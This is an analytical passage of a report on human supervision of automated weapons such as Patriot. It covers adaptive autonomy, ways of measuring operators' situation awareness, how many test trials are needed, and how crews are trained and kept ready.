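Some designers also want the machine to respond to the operator's condition. Adaptive autonomy changes the division of work during a mission, for example by giving the machine more tasks when the operator is overloaded. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which updates the SAT model, argues that transparency must run in both directions, so the machine also needs information about the human. The machine might estimate workload from eye movements or heart rate, although how well such signals reflect SA is a separate question.

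Early results are encouraging but limited. In *Adaptive ground control system of muliple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019) tested an adaptive control station for people supervising several drones. The mission success rate averaged 90.4% with adaptation and 88.4% without it. The gain was small relative to the standard deviation of almost six points, but pupil and gaze measurements indicated a lower workload.

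*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in a simulated Rafale fighter mission. Participants had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and forbidden zones. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that recommended taking over altitude and heading and let them accept or refuse.

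| Assistance | Overall performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) | Alertness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 33% | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Autopilot | 81% | 13% | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| AI recommendations | 89% | 8% | 12.6 | 4.4 |

This was a pilot study, and Paul and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. If participants flew the conditions in the order listed, each first flight with the AI came after practice on the same mission, which could explain part of the improvement. The AI took over only navigation, and the comparison did not include an AI failure. The results give some reason to think pilots can benefit from handing over routine flying at a good moment, but they do not show that a machine should take over decisions to fire.

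Handing such decisions to the weapon when the operator is overloaded has a basic flaw, because the weapon would often gain authority just as it became less competent. Operators often become overloaded because something unusual is happening, such as a burst of contradictory tracks, and this is also when a weapon is most likely to be past its design limits. An enemy who understood the rule could use decoys to overload the operator and trigger the handover.

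Changes of authority can also confuse people who are not overloaded. Puscas describes driving research that found a dangerous region between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they believe the car is doing more than it is. A weapon operator could make the opposite mistake, believing the weapon will wait for approval after it has switched to automatic fire. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the director seems to have misunderstood what the batteries would do, even though people had set their mode. With adaptive autonomy, a weapon can also change mode without anyone ordering it.

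Frequent changes make this worse. If a system takes control when workload is high and returns it when workload falls, taking control may lower the workload enough to make the system return it, and control could switch back and forth within a minute. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower workload threshold for returning control than for taking it, or by setting a minimum time between changes.

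Safer forms of adaptation do not change who has the authority to fire. The machine could show an overloaded operator fewer minor alerts, or take over radio logs and routine navigation. If authority must change, the machine can recommend the change and wait for an answer, as in the Rafale experiment. Paul and colleagues also suggest warnings before control passes between human and machine. However, their broader design would let the AI bypass the human when time is very short, so control could still change unexpectedly in the most urgent cases.

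In 2022, the National Academies still considered whether a machine's awareness of its operator's state improves performance an open question. They also asked how best to help people understand the resulting changes in behaviour.

Adaptation can also give a bored operator more to do. Puscas cites a UK Ministry of Defence report suggesting that interfaces ask operators to search for particular objects or explore anomalies, and an expert who proposes messages prompting them to check the system's status. Endsley told Puscas that the work must be meaningful, which would rule out pressing a button every ten minutes to prove one is awake. Checking an occasional track against the day's flight schedule would be meaningful, because it could reveal a real error and uses the same source the operator would need if the weapon mislabelled an airliner.

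## Measuring whether operators are aware enough

A force that counts on operators to catch a weapon's errors needs evidence that they can. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, examined how the US military gathers such evidence in operational tests, the last trials before a system enters service. They found that testers measure situation awareness inconsistently and rarely use objective measures. Most rely on questionnaires, which give an incomplete picture of what operators know.

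### Four ways to measure awareness

In the earlier example, a frigate is in automatic mode and its system has labelled a climbing airliner "hostile". Testers could measure the operator's awareness in four ways.

| Measure | Sample question or event | What testers score |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe (SAGAT) | "Was the track climbing, level or descending?" | Whether the answer is true |
| Question during the task (SPAM) | "Is the track inside an airline route?" | Time taken to answer correctly |
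| Self-rating (SART) | "How familiar was the situation, from 1 to 10?" | A total of ten ratings |
| Injected fault | The IFF receiver silently stops registering replies | Whether and when the operator intervenes correctly |

In a freeze probe, testers stop a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the displays, ask questions and then restart. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Its questions come from a goal-directed task analysis and cover all three levels of situation awareness. Testers might ask whether the track is climbing (perception), whether its flight path fits an airliner (comprehension) and whether it will cross the firing line within a minute (projection). The score is usually the share of correct answers at each level.

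When testers freeze a simulation to question an operator, they must mark the answers against the simulation's actual state, which may differ from what the display showed. Otherwise an operator who repeats a spoofed position would be marked correct. These freeze probes miss anything the testers did not think to ask about, and they do not show whether the operator would have acted on the knowledge. They also need a simulator, because nobody can pause a real air-defence watch.

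The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while they continue the task. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when the work allows, with all the displays still on. An operator who already knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search. But operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so the test may miss the minutes that matter most. The question can also act as a hint, since an operator asked about airline routes may think of an airliner for the first time.

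In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own experience after the task. In the ten-item form, three ratings cover how demanding the situation was, four cover how much attention the operator could supply, and three cover how well the operator understood the situation. The score is understanding plus supply minus demand.

Suppose two operators both rate each understanding item 6 and each supply item 5, for a total of 38. Their demand ratings are then subtracted. One operator found the watch undemanding and rates each demand item 3, for a score of 29. The other rates each demand item 7 and scores 17. The first operator scores higher even if the watch seemed undemanding only because they failed to notice a missile. Green and colleagues report that SART predicts mission performance only weakly, and that a meta-analysis found it did not predict scores on objective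 questions. Critics often say SART mostly measures workload.

Testers can inject a fault and record what the operator does. This comes closest to what a commander wants to know, and it does not interrupt the task, but testers have to infer awareness from behaviour. An operator who vetoes the shot at the airliner may have noticed that it was climbing, or may have vetoed every shot that day. If the operator doesn't veto it, they may still have understood the situation but been unable to find the right control. Green and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that an operator who performs well has good situation awareness.

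For a crew, testers have to ask each member about their own job, then ask everyone about the facts they should share, such as the weapon's mode. The National Academies cite several studies in which various measures of team situation awareness predicted team performance. But a crew's total score could be high even if the person with the veto is the only one who doesn't know the mode.

### Do freeze probes test memory?

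The most persistent objection to SAGAT is that it blanks the displays. An experienced operator may not bother to remember an altitude that is always on the screen, and may be right not to. This operator would score poorly on a freeze probe, which tests recall, but would get credit under SPAM for knowing where to look.

Sarter and Woods raised a different concern in 1995. They argued that pausing to ask people questions could change the awareness that testers want to measure, because a question can prompt people to recall something they would not otherwise have considered. Such prompts can raise the score, just as forgetting can lower it.

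Endsley answered the first objection in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (online 2019, print 2021). The review found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. If SAGAT mainly tested memory, people with better working memory should have scored higher. This is reasonable evidence against the objection, but small studies can easily miss a modest link. Memory could also affect scores when the list of questions is long, because an operator answering the last one is recalling a scene from some time ago.

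For weapons, the answer depends partly on how much time the operator has. Forgetting an altitude does little harm if there are two minutes to look it up, but an operator with ten seconds may have to rely on what they already know. The objection is also weaker for comprehension and projection. The display may not show that a track is behaving like a delayed airliner, so the operator has to have worked it out.

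### Endsley's meta-analysis and its critics

Endsley's review compared the sensitivity of SAGAT and SPAM, meaning how often each detected a difference that researchers expected, such as one between novices and experts or between two displays. SAGAT detected it in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that had used it as intended. SPAM detected it in 64% of studies. The review also covered whether the measures disrupted people. Six of the 15 studies that checked this for SPAM found worse performance or higher workload, while none of the 11 that checked it for SAGAT did.

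The review also reported that SA predicted performance well. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed that much of this predictive strength came from the review's method. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, because not every kind of SA is relevant to every measure of performance. When Bakdash and colleagues, most of whom worked for the US Army's research laboratory, used all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

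Endsley had also counted a paper as showing that SA predicts performance if it contained at least one significant result. Papers that ran more tests were therefore more likely to count. With 24 participants, the median in these papers, and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant. With three such tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 79% if the tests are treated as independent.

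Bakdash and colleagues say the sensitivity figures come from the same kind of counting, although they did not recalculate them. Using SAGAT as intended includes analysing each SA level or question separately, which gives a study more chances to find a difference and could explain part of SAGAT's rise to 94%. SAGAT may still be the better measure, but the gap between 94% and 64% does not reliably show how much better.

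A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 correlations from 77 papers and ten measures of SA. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for an individual result. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) also found a moderate positive association across 87 studies.

A correlation of 0.26 is real but small. If both scores follow a normal distribution, an operator in the top half for SA has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen operator. The studies covered many tasks, and the link might be stronger where success depends on noticing one fact, as it often does when a weapon mislabels a target. Noisy measures of SA would also make a strong link look weaker. But nobody can assume a strong link for a given weapon without testing it.

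### Estimating awareness from the body

Since freeze probes cannot run during a real watch, researchers have looked for signs of SA in operators' bodies. A machine that could read them might notice a drifting operator without asking anything. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested this with 31 people and an aircraft simulation. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.)

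Participants spent 24 minutes watching dials, managing fuel, answering radio calls and taking over when an autopilot failed. The simulation stopped 12 times, every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Each time, they answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, six for each level of situation awareness. They might have to say whether a pump was on, whether a tank's fuel level was rising, and whether the tank would fall below its lower limit within 30 seconds. Six kinds of sensor recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), blood oxygen at the front of the brain, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance.

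The researchers then built statistical models that predicted the SA scores from the sensor data, and tested them on trials they had held back. They reported the results as Q², where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average score, and a negative value means worse than that.

| SA level | One model for all sensors | Separate models combined | EEG and eye tracking combined |
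|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

As a check, Smith and colleagues shuffled the scores across trials and built 50 sets of models from the shuffled data. None did as well as the models built from the correctly matched scores, so the signals carry some information about SA. But the predictions of total SA were still off by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, and they accept that this "may not yet be useful at an engineering level".

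The figures may also overstate how well the models would work for a new operator, because every participant appeared in both the training and test data. If some people had consistently high SA and also, say, unusually large pupils, a model could do well partly by identifying the person. Shuffling the scores removes that pattern too, so the check cannot rule out this possibility. The researchers also averaged each score with those of neighbouring trials, which reduces noise but means that test scores could overlap with training scores.

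Most participants had some experience with aircraft, flight simulators or aerospace displays, but not all were trained experts, and none supervised a weapon. Comprehension was the hardest level to predict with a single model, and operators often need it to doubt a label. Even a much better model could miss a mistaken belief, because an operator who firmly believes that a climbing airliner is descending may be alert, engaged and looking at the right part of the screen. Sensors would probably be more useful for detecting that someone has stopped paying attention during a quiet watch.

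### People monitoring cars and drones

One experiment shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and research staff to monitor a self-driving car and an autonomous drone, both simulated. After about ten seconds, an alert sounded and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second. These vehicles could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

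Participants used screens alone, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or both. The screens were off in the vest-only condition. Each person completed three trials in each of the six conditions and filled in SART after every trial.

| Information | Average SART score, car | Average SART score, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

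Participants rated their situation awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. They rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, alone or alongside the screens, than with the screens only, and their workload ratings did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness in this kind of monitoring.

Self-ratings cannot support that conclusion. Participants said their awareness improved when the screens went dark, but they may have known more or only felt less burdened. The average scores for each part of SART partly support the second explanation. When participants switched from screens to the vest, lower ratings for demand accounted for more than half of the rise in the overall score, for both the car and the drone. Ratings for understanding rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant.

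Wang and colleagues could have scored awareness objectively. After each trial, participants said aloud how many hazards there had been, where they were and in what order they had come. Comparing those reports with the actual hazards would have shown whether the vest improved perception, but the analysis used only the ratings. Wang and colleagues rightly examined the three parts of SART separately, because earlier research had found that demand and supply overlap with workload. In their own data, demand rose and fell with workload in all six conditions.

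The vest's signals were also always correct. A weapon operator has to notice when the machine is wrong, but a vest would vibrate the same way for a false track as for a real missile. The experiment involved no intervention and no long wait, so it cannot show whether such a vest would help an operator stop a mistaken engagement.

### Why no score is a pass mark

A standard such as "operators must score 80% on a freeze probe" means little by itself, because testers can raise or lower scores by changing the questions. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six, or 81%. But the questions were yes-or-no, so someone who knew nothing would get about half of them right by guessing. If participants guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 62% of the answers.

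An average score can also hide an operator's mistake about a critical fact. An operator who answers 17 of 18 questions correctly scores 94%, but if the wrong answer is about the weapon's mode, the mistake could lead to another launch like the one in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

A useful threshold must be based on how situation awareness relates to successful intervention in the scenarios the weapon is likely to meet. Testers identify the questions that bear on each intervention, then run many trials, each with a failure, and compare the operators' answers with what they did. Suppose 120 trials with a mislabelled friendly jet gave these results.

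| Correct answers to ten critical questions | Trials | Correct interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| 7 or 8 | 40 | 34 (85%) |
| 6 or fewer | 40 | 20 (50%) |

If commanders need operators to succeed 90% of the time, a score of 9 looks like the right threshold. This is uncertain, because with 38 successes in 40 trials the true rate could be as low as 85%. The threshold would also apply only to this failure and this time budget. If operators had half as long to act, even those with a perfect score might act too late.

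It is difficult to measure both an operator's awareness and their intervention in the same trial. If testers freeze the simulation just before the operator must act, their questions may prompt the intervention. If they freeze it much earlier, the operator's awareness may have changed by the time of the failure. To reduce prompting, testers can ask about many topics so that no question points to the fault. They can also run some trials without a freeze to check whether operators do worse without the questions.

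A threshold found this way also does not prove that higher SA caused the successes, because better crews may both know more and act faster. Bakdash warns that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance. A new display that raises operators' scores on the questions from 7 to 9 therefore still needs a test with injected faults. The SA scores then help explain the results. If operators know all the relevant facts but still fail to stop a wrongful engagement, the designers should look at the controls or the chain of command before they change the display.

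### What a sound test would look like

The test should use crews the force would actually send, with their normal training and in their normal positions. Engineers who built the weapon know more about its weaknesses than these crews would, and students usually know too little about air defence. Testers should play the people outside the crew, such as air traffic controllers, and supply some facts only if the crew asks. In the frigate example, knowing that the airliner left late settles much of the doubt, but the crew may have to ask when it departed.

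Long quiet periods come next, because they produce the boredom and complacency that erode awareness. Freeze probes break up that quiet, since the usual guidance is to stop the simulation and question the operator at least two or three times per scenario, three to six minutes apart. Green and colleagues suggest asking these questions in separate exercises that last less than a day and involve only some of the participants. The long watches can then run without interruption and end in a failure.

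Green and colleagues also propose a measure that would not interrupt anything. Commanders already list the facts they most need about the enemy and the surroundings, which the US military calls essential elements of information. Testers could check what share of these a crew reports, how accurately and how fast. Nobody has validated the idea, and it would miss facts that a crew knows but has no reason to report. Still, it would take little effort to try alongside the other measures.

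The failures should come without warning and lie beyond the weapon's design limits. Only some should trigger an alarm. A friendly jet with a dead transponder, a convincing decoy and a receiver that fails intermittently would each test something different. A crew's response to the first failure is the most informative, because people become quicker and more suspicious afterwards. Crews that know they are being tested will be more alert than usual even before the first failure. A force can reduce this effect by hiding the failures in routine simulator training.

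If the weapon will depend on a communications link, testers should degrade that link during the test. They should vary the delay unpredictably, drop some updates and sometimes cut the link. They should record whether the operator noticed that the displayed information was out of date, as well as whether the command arrived in time.

Finally, the test must count both wrongful engagements, where the crew lets the weapon fire at something it should have spared, and wrongful aborts, where the crew stops a justified shot. If it counted only wrongful engagements, a crew that vetoed everything would get a perfect score. Suppose that crew A stops 95% of unjustified shots but also 30% of justified ones, while crew B stops 85% and 2%. If one in every 1,000 shots the weapon attempts is unjustified, then over 100,000 attempts the crews would do the following:

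| | Wrong engagements stopped, out of 100 | Correct engagements stopped, out of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 95 | 29,970 |
| Crew B | 85 | 1,998 |

Crew A would probably be the worse crew by far for a ship under missile attack, but it looks better if testers inject only faults. Which crew a commander should prefer depends on how many people each kind of error could kill, and commanders should decide that before they see the results. The test also needs plenty of genuine attacks, or crews will learn to assume that anything unusual is a fault.

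### How many trials are enough

Suppose a force wants to show that crews intervene correctly at least 95% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. To claim the result with 95% confidence, the force needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

*0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

The smallest whole number that works is 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. For a success rate of 99%, replacing 0.95 with 0.99 gives 299. One failure raises both numbers considerably.

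| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show 95% | Trials needed to show 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

The force should choose the row before testing starts. If it plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 93, it gives itself a second chance to pass, and its confidence in the result falls below 95%.

A flawless run of 59 trials is also hard to achieve. Crews with a true success rate of 99% would still have a 45% chance of failing at least once. A force that expects to pass therefore needs either crews much better than the standard or a longer test that allows some failures. Each claim also needs its own trials. Showing 95% success at stopping wrongful engagements and at allowing justified ones takes at least 59 trials of each kind, and a claim about decoys needs trials with decoys.

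All these figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the likely result of another. Repeated trials with one crew are not independent, because the crew brings the same training, habits and misunderstandings to every trial and learns from earlier ones. In an extreme case, 90% of a force's crews understand a fault and always handle it, while the other 10% do not understand it and always fail. If testers pick one crew and run 59 trials, they have a 90% chance of a flawless result, although the force's true success rate is only 90%. If they test 59 different crews once each, the chance of a flawless result falls to about 0.2%.

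Researchers also make the mistake of treating repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. Bakdash and colleagues found it in ten of the 38 papers they reviewed. One paper with ten participants reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant, using a calculation that would have needed 54 participants. With ten, a correlation of that size is far from significant.

Using several crews several times each is a compromise. If each crew completes *m* trials, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same crew, a total of *n* trials is worth roughly

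*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With 20 crews, three trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 trials are worth about 38. More trials per crew help less and less. Ten crews with the same correlation could never provide the equivalent of more than about 33 independent trials, however often they repeated the test. The formula is only approximate for results that are nearly all successes, and a force would have to estimate the correlation from its own data.

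Repeated trials make sense for judging whether one particular crew is ready. Testers should still vary the failures and spread the trials over weeks, since a crew that has just seen a failed transponder will look for another.

Many forces will not have 59 crews to spare for long simulated watches, let alone 299, but they can test fewer crews and make a weaker claim. Twenty flawless trials with 20 different crews show a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence, so planners would have to allow for operators missing up to about one error in seven.

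## Training and crew practices that keep operators ready

A crew that passes a demanding test can be unready a few months later. Its knowledge of how the weapon works goes out of date when engineers change the software, and its skill at doing the machine's work by hand fades without practice. It must also rebuild its awareness of the situation on every watch. A crew can have any one of these without the others. Operators may know the system thoroughly but not know that the IFF receiver failed an hour ago, or they may know about the failure but be too out of practice to identify aircraft without the receiver.

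MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers may go a whole career without performing some tasks for real, yet must stay prepared for them. Operators of automated systems likewise seldom use their manual skills but must keep them. Stopping a weapon's mistaken engagement is both a rare task and a manual one, so operators will hardly ever learn it from ordinary duty.

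### What Patriot soldiers considered most harmful

In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues asked 29 Patriot soldiers what goes wrong when people supervise the system. Fifteen were operators, averaging 2.9 years' experience on Patriot, and most of the rest were trainers and evaluators with ten years or more. The researchers wrote eight problems from earlier literature on cards. Each soldier sorted the cards by how much harm the problem could do to a mission, explained the order, and discussed causes, consequences and possible training. The researchers also observed nine training sessions and reviews.

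In the table, 8 is the most harmful position and 1 the least. The analysis left out three participants from communications and launcher jobs.

| Problem | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 |
| Failure to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 | 6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 7 |
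| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one piece of information) | 4.8 | 6 |
| Insufficient mode awareness | 4.3 | 5 |
| Trouble identifying tracks | 3.8 | 4 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 1 |
| Double-hatting (managing system settings and fire control at once) | 2.8 | 1 |

Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. A soldier might know which settings to change after a particular message but not how the change affected the system's performance. That is enough for normal operation, but not to tell whether an odd reading comes from the enemy, the weather or a fault.

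Automation bias ranked second to last among the problems. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply go along with the machine's firing decisions. This is weak reassurance, because people seldom notice when they accept an output without checking it. Scores for automation bias also varied more than those for any other problem. Warrant officers who specialise in Patriot's tactics and technical workings, the most expert group, worried about it more than the others. Drzymala and colleagues suspect that knowing the system better makes people more alert to this danger, but the groups were too small to compare statistically.

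The first and last items on the list may also describe the same failure, since the interviews linked automation bias to missing knowledge. An operator who does not know that a maintenance fault makes the system classify tracks less accurately will accept a wrong label even without trusting the machine too much. If so, warning operators against automation bias does little good unless they also learn when the automation goes wrong.

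This ranking shows what soldiers worry about, which may differ from what causes accidents. Mode awareness came only fifth, and some soldiers dismissed it because their training covered it. Yet a misunderstanding of the mode seems to have led to the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown.

Drzymala and colleagues made seven proposals for training:

- Teach operators why the system behaves as it does, including its limits, as well as which settings to change.
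- Have crews work through the "third and fourth order effects" of an action, in team discussions away from the console.
- Give trainees an early picture of how the crew, the system and the higher headquarters fit together.
- Specify which data and messages a crew needs for situational awareness, and who supplies them.
- Teach crews how to coordinate, so that they do not have to find out by trial and error.
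- Train people in one another's jobs before deployment.
- Score the skills of supervision separately from results such as a destroyed missile.

The 2003 order to ready the launchers had such further effects, and a crew that had discussed them beforehand might have foreseen the launch. But the seven proposals come from interviews and earlier research, and the study did not test whether any of them makes crews better at stopping a wrongful engagement.

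### Why drills fail beyond the design limits

A drill teaches a crew to give a set response to a familiar set of signs. Hawley and Mares (2007) explain in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that experts under time pressure do something similar when they recognise a pattern, recall what worked before and run through it in their heads. This method is fast, and it works when the pattern means what it has meant before.

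When a weapon operates outside its design limits, a pattern the crew recognizes can have a cause they never saw in training. If every fast, silent, incoming track in training was a missile, the crew has learned to treat any such track as a missile, even when it is a damaged friendly jet. More repetition of the same training makes them quicker and more confident in the wrong response.

Hawley and Mares therefore distinguish routine expertise, reliable performance when there is little ambiguity, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise that the routine no longer fits and work out another response. They still see a need for drills, because adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise and a crew that has to search for the abort control has little attention left for the track. But they criticise Army training because it tended to stop at the routine stage.

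Drills can also fail because the crew is surprised. EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that startled pilots may discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Crews therefore need to practice recovering from surprise as well as carrying out procedures.

### Training with unfamiliar cases

An experiment with airline pilots supports unpredictable training. Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a small propeller aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Half knew which failure was coming and repeated it in the same form. The other half practised without knowing, and the timing and side of the failures varied, as did the wind. According to PsyPost's *Unpredictable simulator training can improve pilots' responses to surprising situations* (2018), the pilots with unpredictable training used throttle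 and airspeed more effectively in a later test that combined failures in a new way.

During practice, however, that group had taken longer to identify the failures. An instructor who judged the two methods by practice performance would have picked the worse one. Armed forces that reward crews for smooth exercises could easily make this mistake.

The experiment measured what pilots did in an emergency, which is much better evidence than their opinion of the course. But the pilots took the test soon after they practiced, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. They were also flying by hand, whereas a weapon operator must first notice the failure, perhaps after hours of quiet.

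Trainers have to keep writing new surprises. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who start to recognise it and play to win. Exercises that only copy the errors of 2003 would prepare crews for those errors and might suggest that there are no other kinds. A trainer could still teach that the identification data may be wrong, but change the cause from a dead transponder to a spoofed signal or a merged track. As in testing, some of the odd-looking tracks must turn out to be real missiles.

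Feedback has to come immediately after a decision and explain why it was right or wrong. This matters especially when a crew reaches the right result for a bad reason, such as a habit of vetoing every shot.

The US Army has tried a desktop course that is cheaper than a full simulator. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) describe how they built the course around rare and awkward decisions, such as whether to repair a degraded system or fight on with it while targets approach. The course contains no classified details and does not reproduce Patriot's controls. It scores decisions by how closely they match the consensus of experienced Patriot personnel.

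Twenty soldiers took the course in a little over two hours. Average scores were 76% on the easiest module and between 42% and 53% on the three hardest. Afterwards, the soldiers rated their own understanding significantly higher in six of eleven areas, including setting priorities and anticipating a hostile formation's intent. Their self-rated gain in countering a wrong classification of a track, the skill most relevant to friendly fire, was not significant. Before the course, only 6 of the 20 said their unit's training always covered this skill.

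Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether soldiers' decisions in operations improved. They also scored soldiers against experts' answers. Some soldiers disputed those answers, notably after giving low priority to a swarm of Harpys (drones that attack radars) that the experts considered far more urgent. The experts were probably right about the Harpys, but when nobody has seen a failure before, agreeing with experts may only show that the trainee shares their assumptions.

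*Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), by the Norwegian defence researchers Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues, proposes a course for people who supervise drone swarms. Trainees first learn which tasks the swarm can do alone in simple and complex surroundings. They then study how this changes as conditions change, for example when more civilians appear near a target. Finally, they plan and run simulated missions in which they practise the most important decision for intervention, when to step in and when to leave the swarm alone, and get feedback on their choices. The paper reports no results from the course.

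Time is another obstacle. The American battalion described by Hawley and Mares expected soldiers to reach the entry-level crew certification within 180 days of arrival and the most advanced level within 270. Interviewees on Hawley's project called the entry-level certificate a "learners permit". Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before it fully certified a Patriot tactical control officer, and American en-route air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months. The American battalion's schedule looks optimistic by comparison, though these figures do not show how many errors the extra time prevents.

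### Which skills fade under automation

Automation erodes some of an operator's skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers removed different kinds of automation in turn, so that the pilots had to control the aircraft, navigate, or detect instrument failures themselves.

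The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the automation off. Their navigation was much worse. They could tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error of this kind.

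For the failure tests, the researchers secretly disabled the warning system. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other instruments. All five who did not check strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. When blocked sensors made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

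The pilots therefore noticed problems easily but struggled to work out which source to believe and to act on the answer in time. An operator deciding whether a "hostile" label is right faces much the same task. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, which is consistent with the case for varied training.

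The study has no record of how well these pilots navigated earlier in their careers, so it can only infer that their skills faded. In an older experiment that the paper describes, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) measured skill loss by training pilots to proficiency and testing them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they had forgotten much of the procedural and mental work.

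Weapon crews probably follow the same pattern. Operators are likely to remember how to enter an abort command, and more likely to lose the ability to classify a track from its height, speed and emissions. A refresher on pressing the right switches would therefore maintain the skill they are least likely to lose. They should regularly classify tracks in a simulator with the machine's labels hidden, and sometimes with one sensor giving false readings. Four months without practice was too long for the pilots in 1971, but the right interval for weapon crews may differ. A force can find it by testing crews at different intervals after training.

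### Rotation, rest and active tasks

Patriot operators on deployment typically work shifts of 12 to 24 hours, according to Drzymala and colleagues. They seldom monitor for nearly that long in training, so they first face a real test of their vigilance in a war zone. The more experienced soldiers in the study recognised that people rely more on the automation as their vigilance drops.

This is a good reason to shorten turns at the screen, but the study did not compare watches of different lengths, so it does not show how short they should be. If a small crew cannot shorten its duty period, its members can still swap jobs during it, provided they have trained in one another's roles. Swapping relieves monotony but does not replace sleep, so an operator who has been awake for 20 hours will still be tired after changing jobs.

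Crews can also lose information at each handover. Suppose an important fact is lost in one handover in 20. With a handover every four hours, a 12-hour period has two handovers and about a 10% chance of at least one such loss. With a handover every two hours, it has five and a 23% chance. Staggering handovers helps because someone who knows the recent history is always present.

Casner's experiment gives some support for keeping operators busy with real work. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation, 12% when they moved the controls themselves under computer guidance, and 7% when they flew without that guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56). Wandering attention may have caused their skills to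 fade, or weaker navigators may have found it harder to stay engaged.

An air-defence crew could apply this by occasionally classifying a routine track before looking at the machine's label, then comparing the two. Like the checks against the flight schedule suggested earlier, this might expose a real fault, and it also keeps the crew practised at classifying tracks. The crew should stop doing this as soon as an attack begins. Casner and colleagues are doubtful about urging people to monitor more actively instead, and question whether anyone can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

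### Briefings and handovers

Crews can act on a known fault only if they are told about it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) recounts that a series of tests before the 2003 war showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training and unit procedures did not include this information.

The same paper puts the time for the decision to fire on the British Tornado at less than 10 seconds. That is too short to learn about a software weakness and work out what it means. A crew that already knew Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile would at least have had a specific reason for doubt, even if it could do little to check the track.

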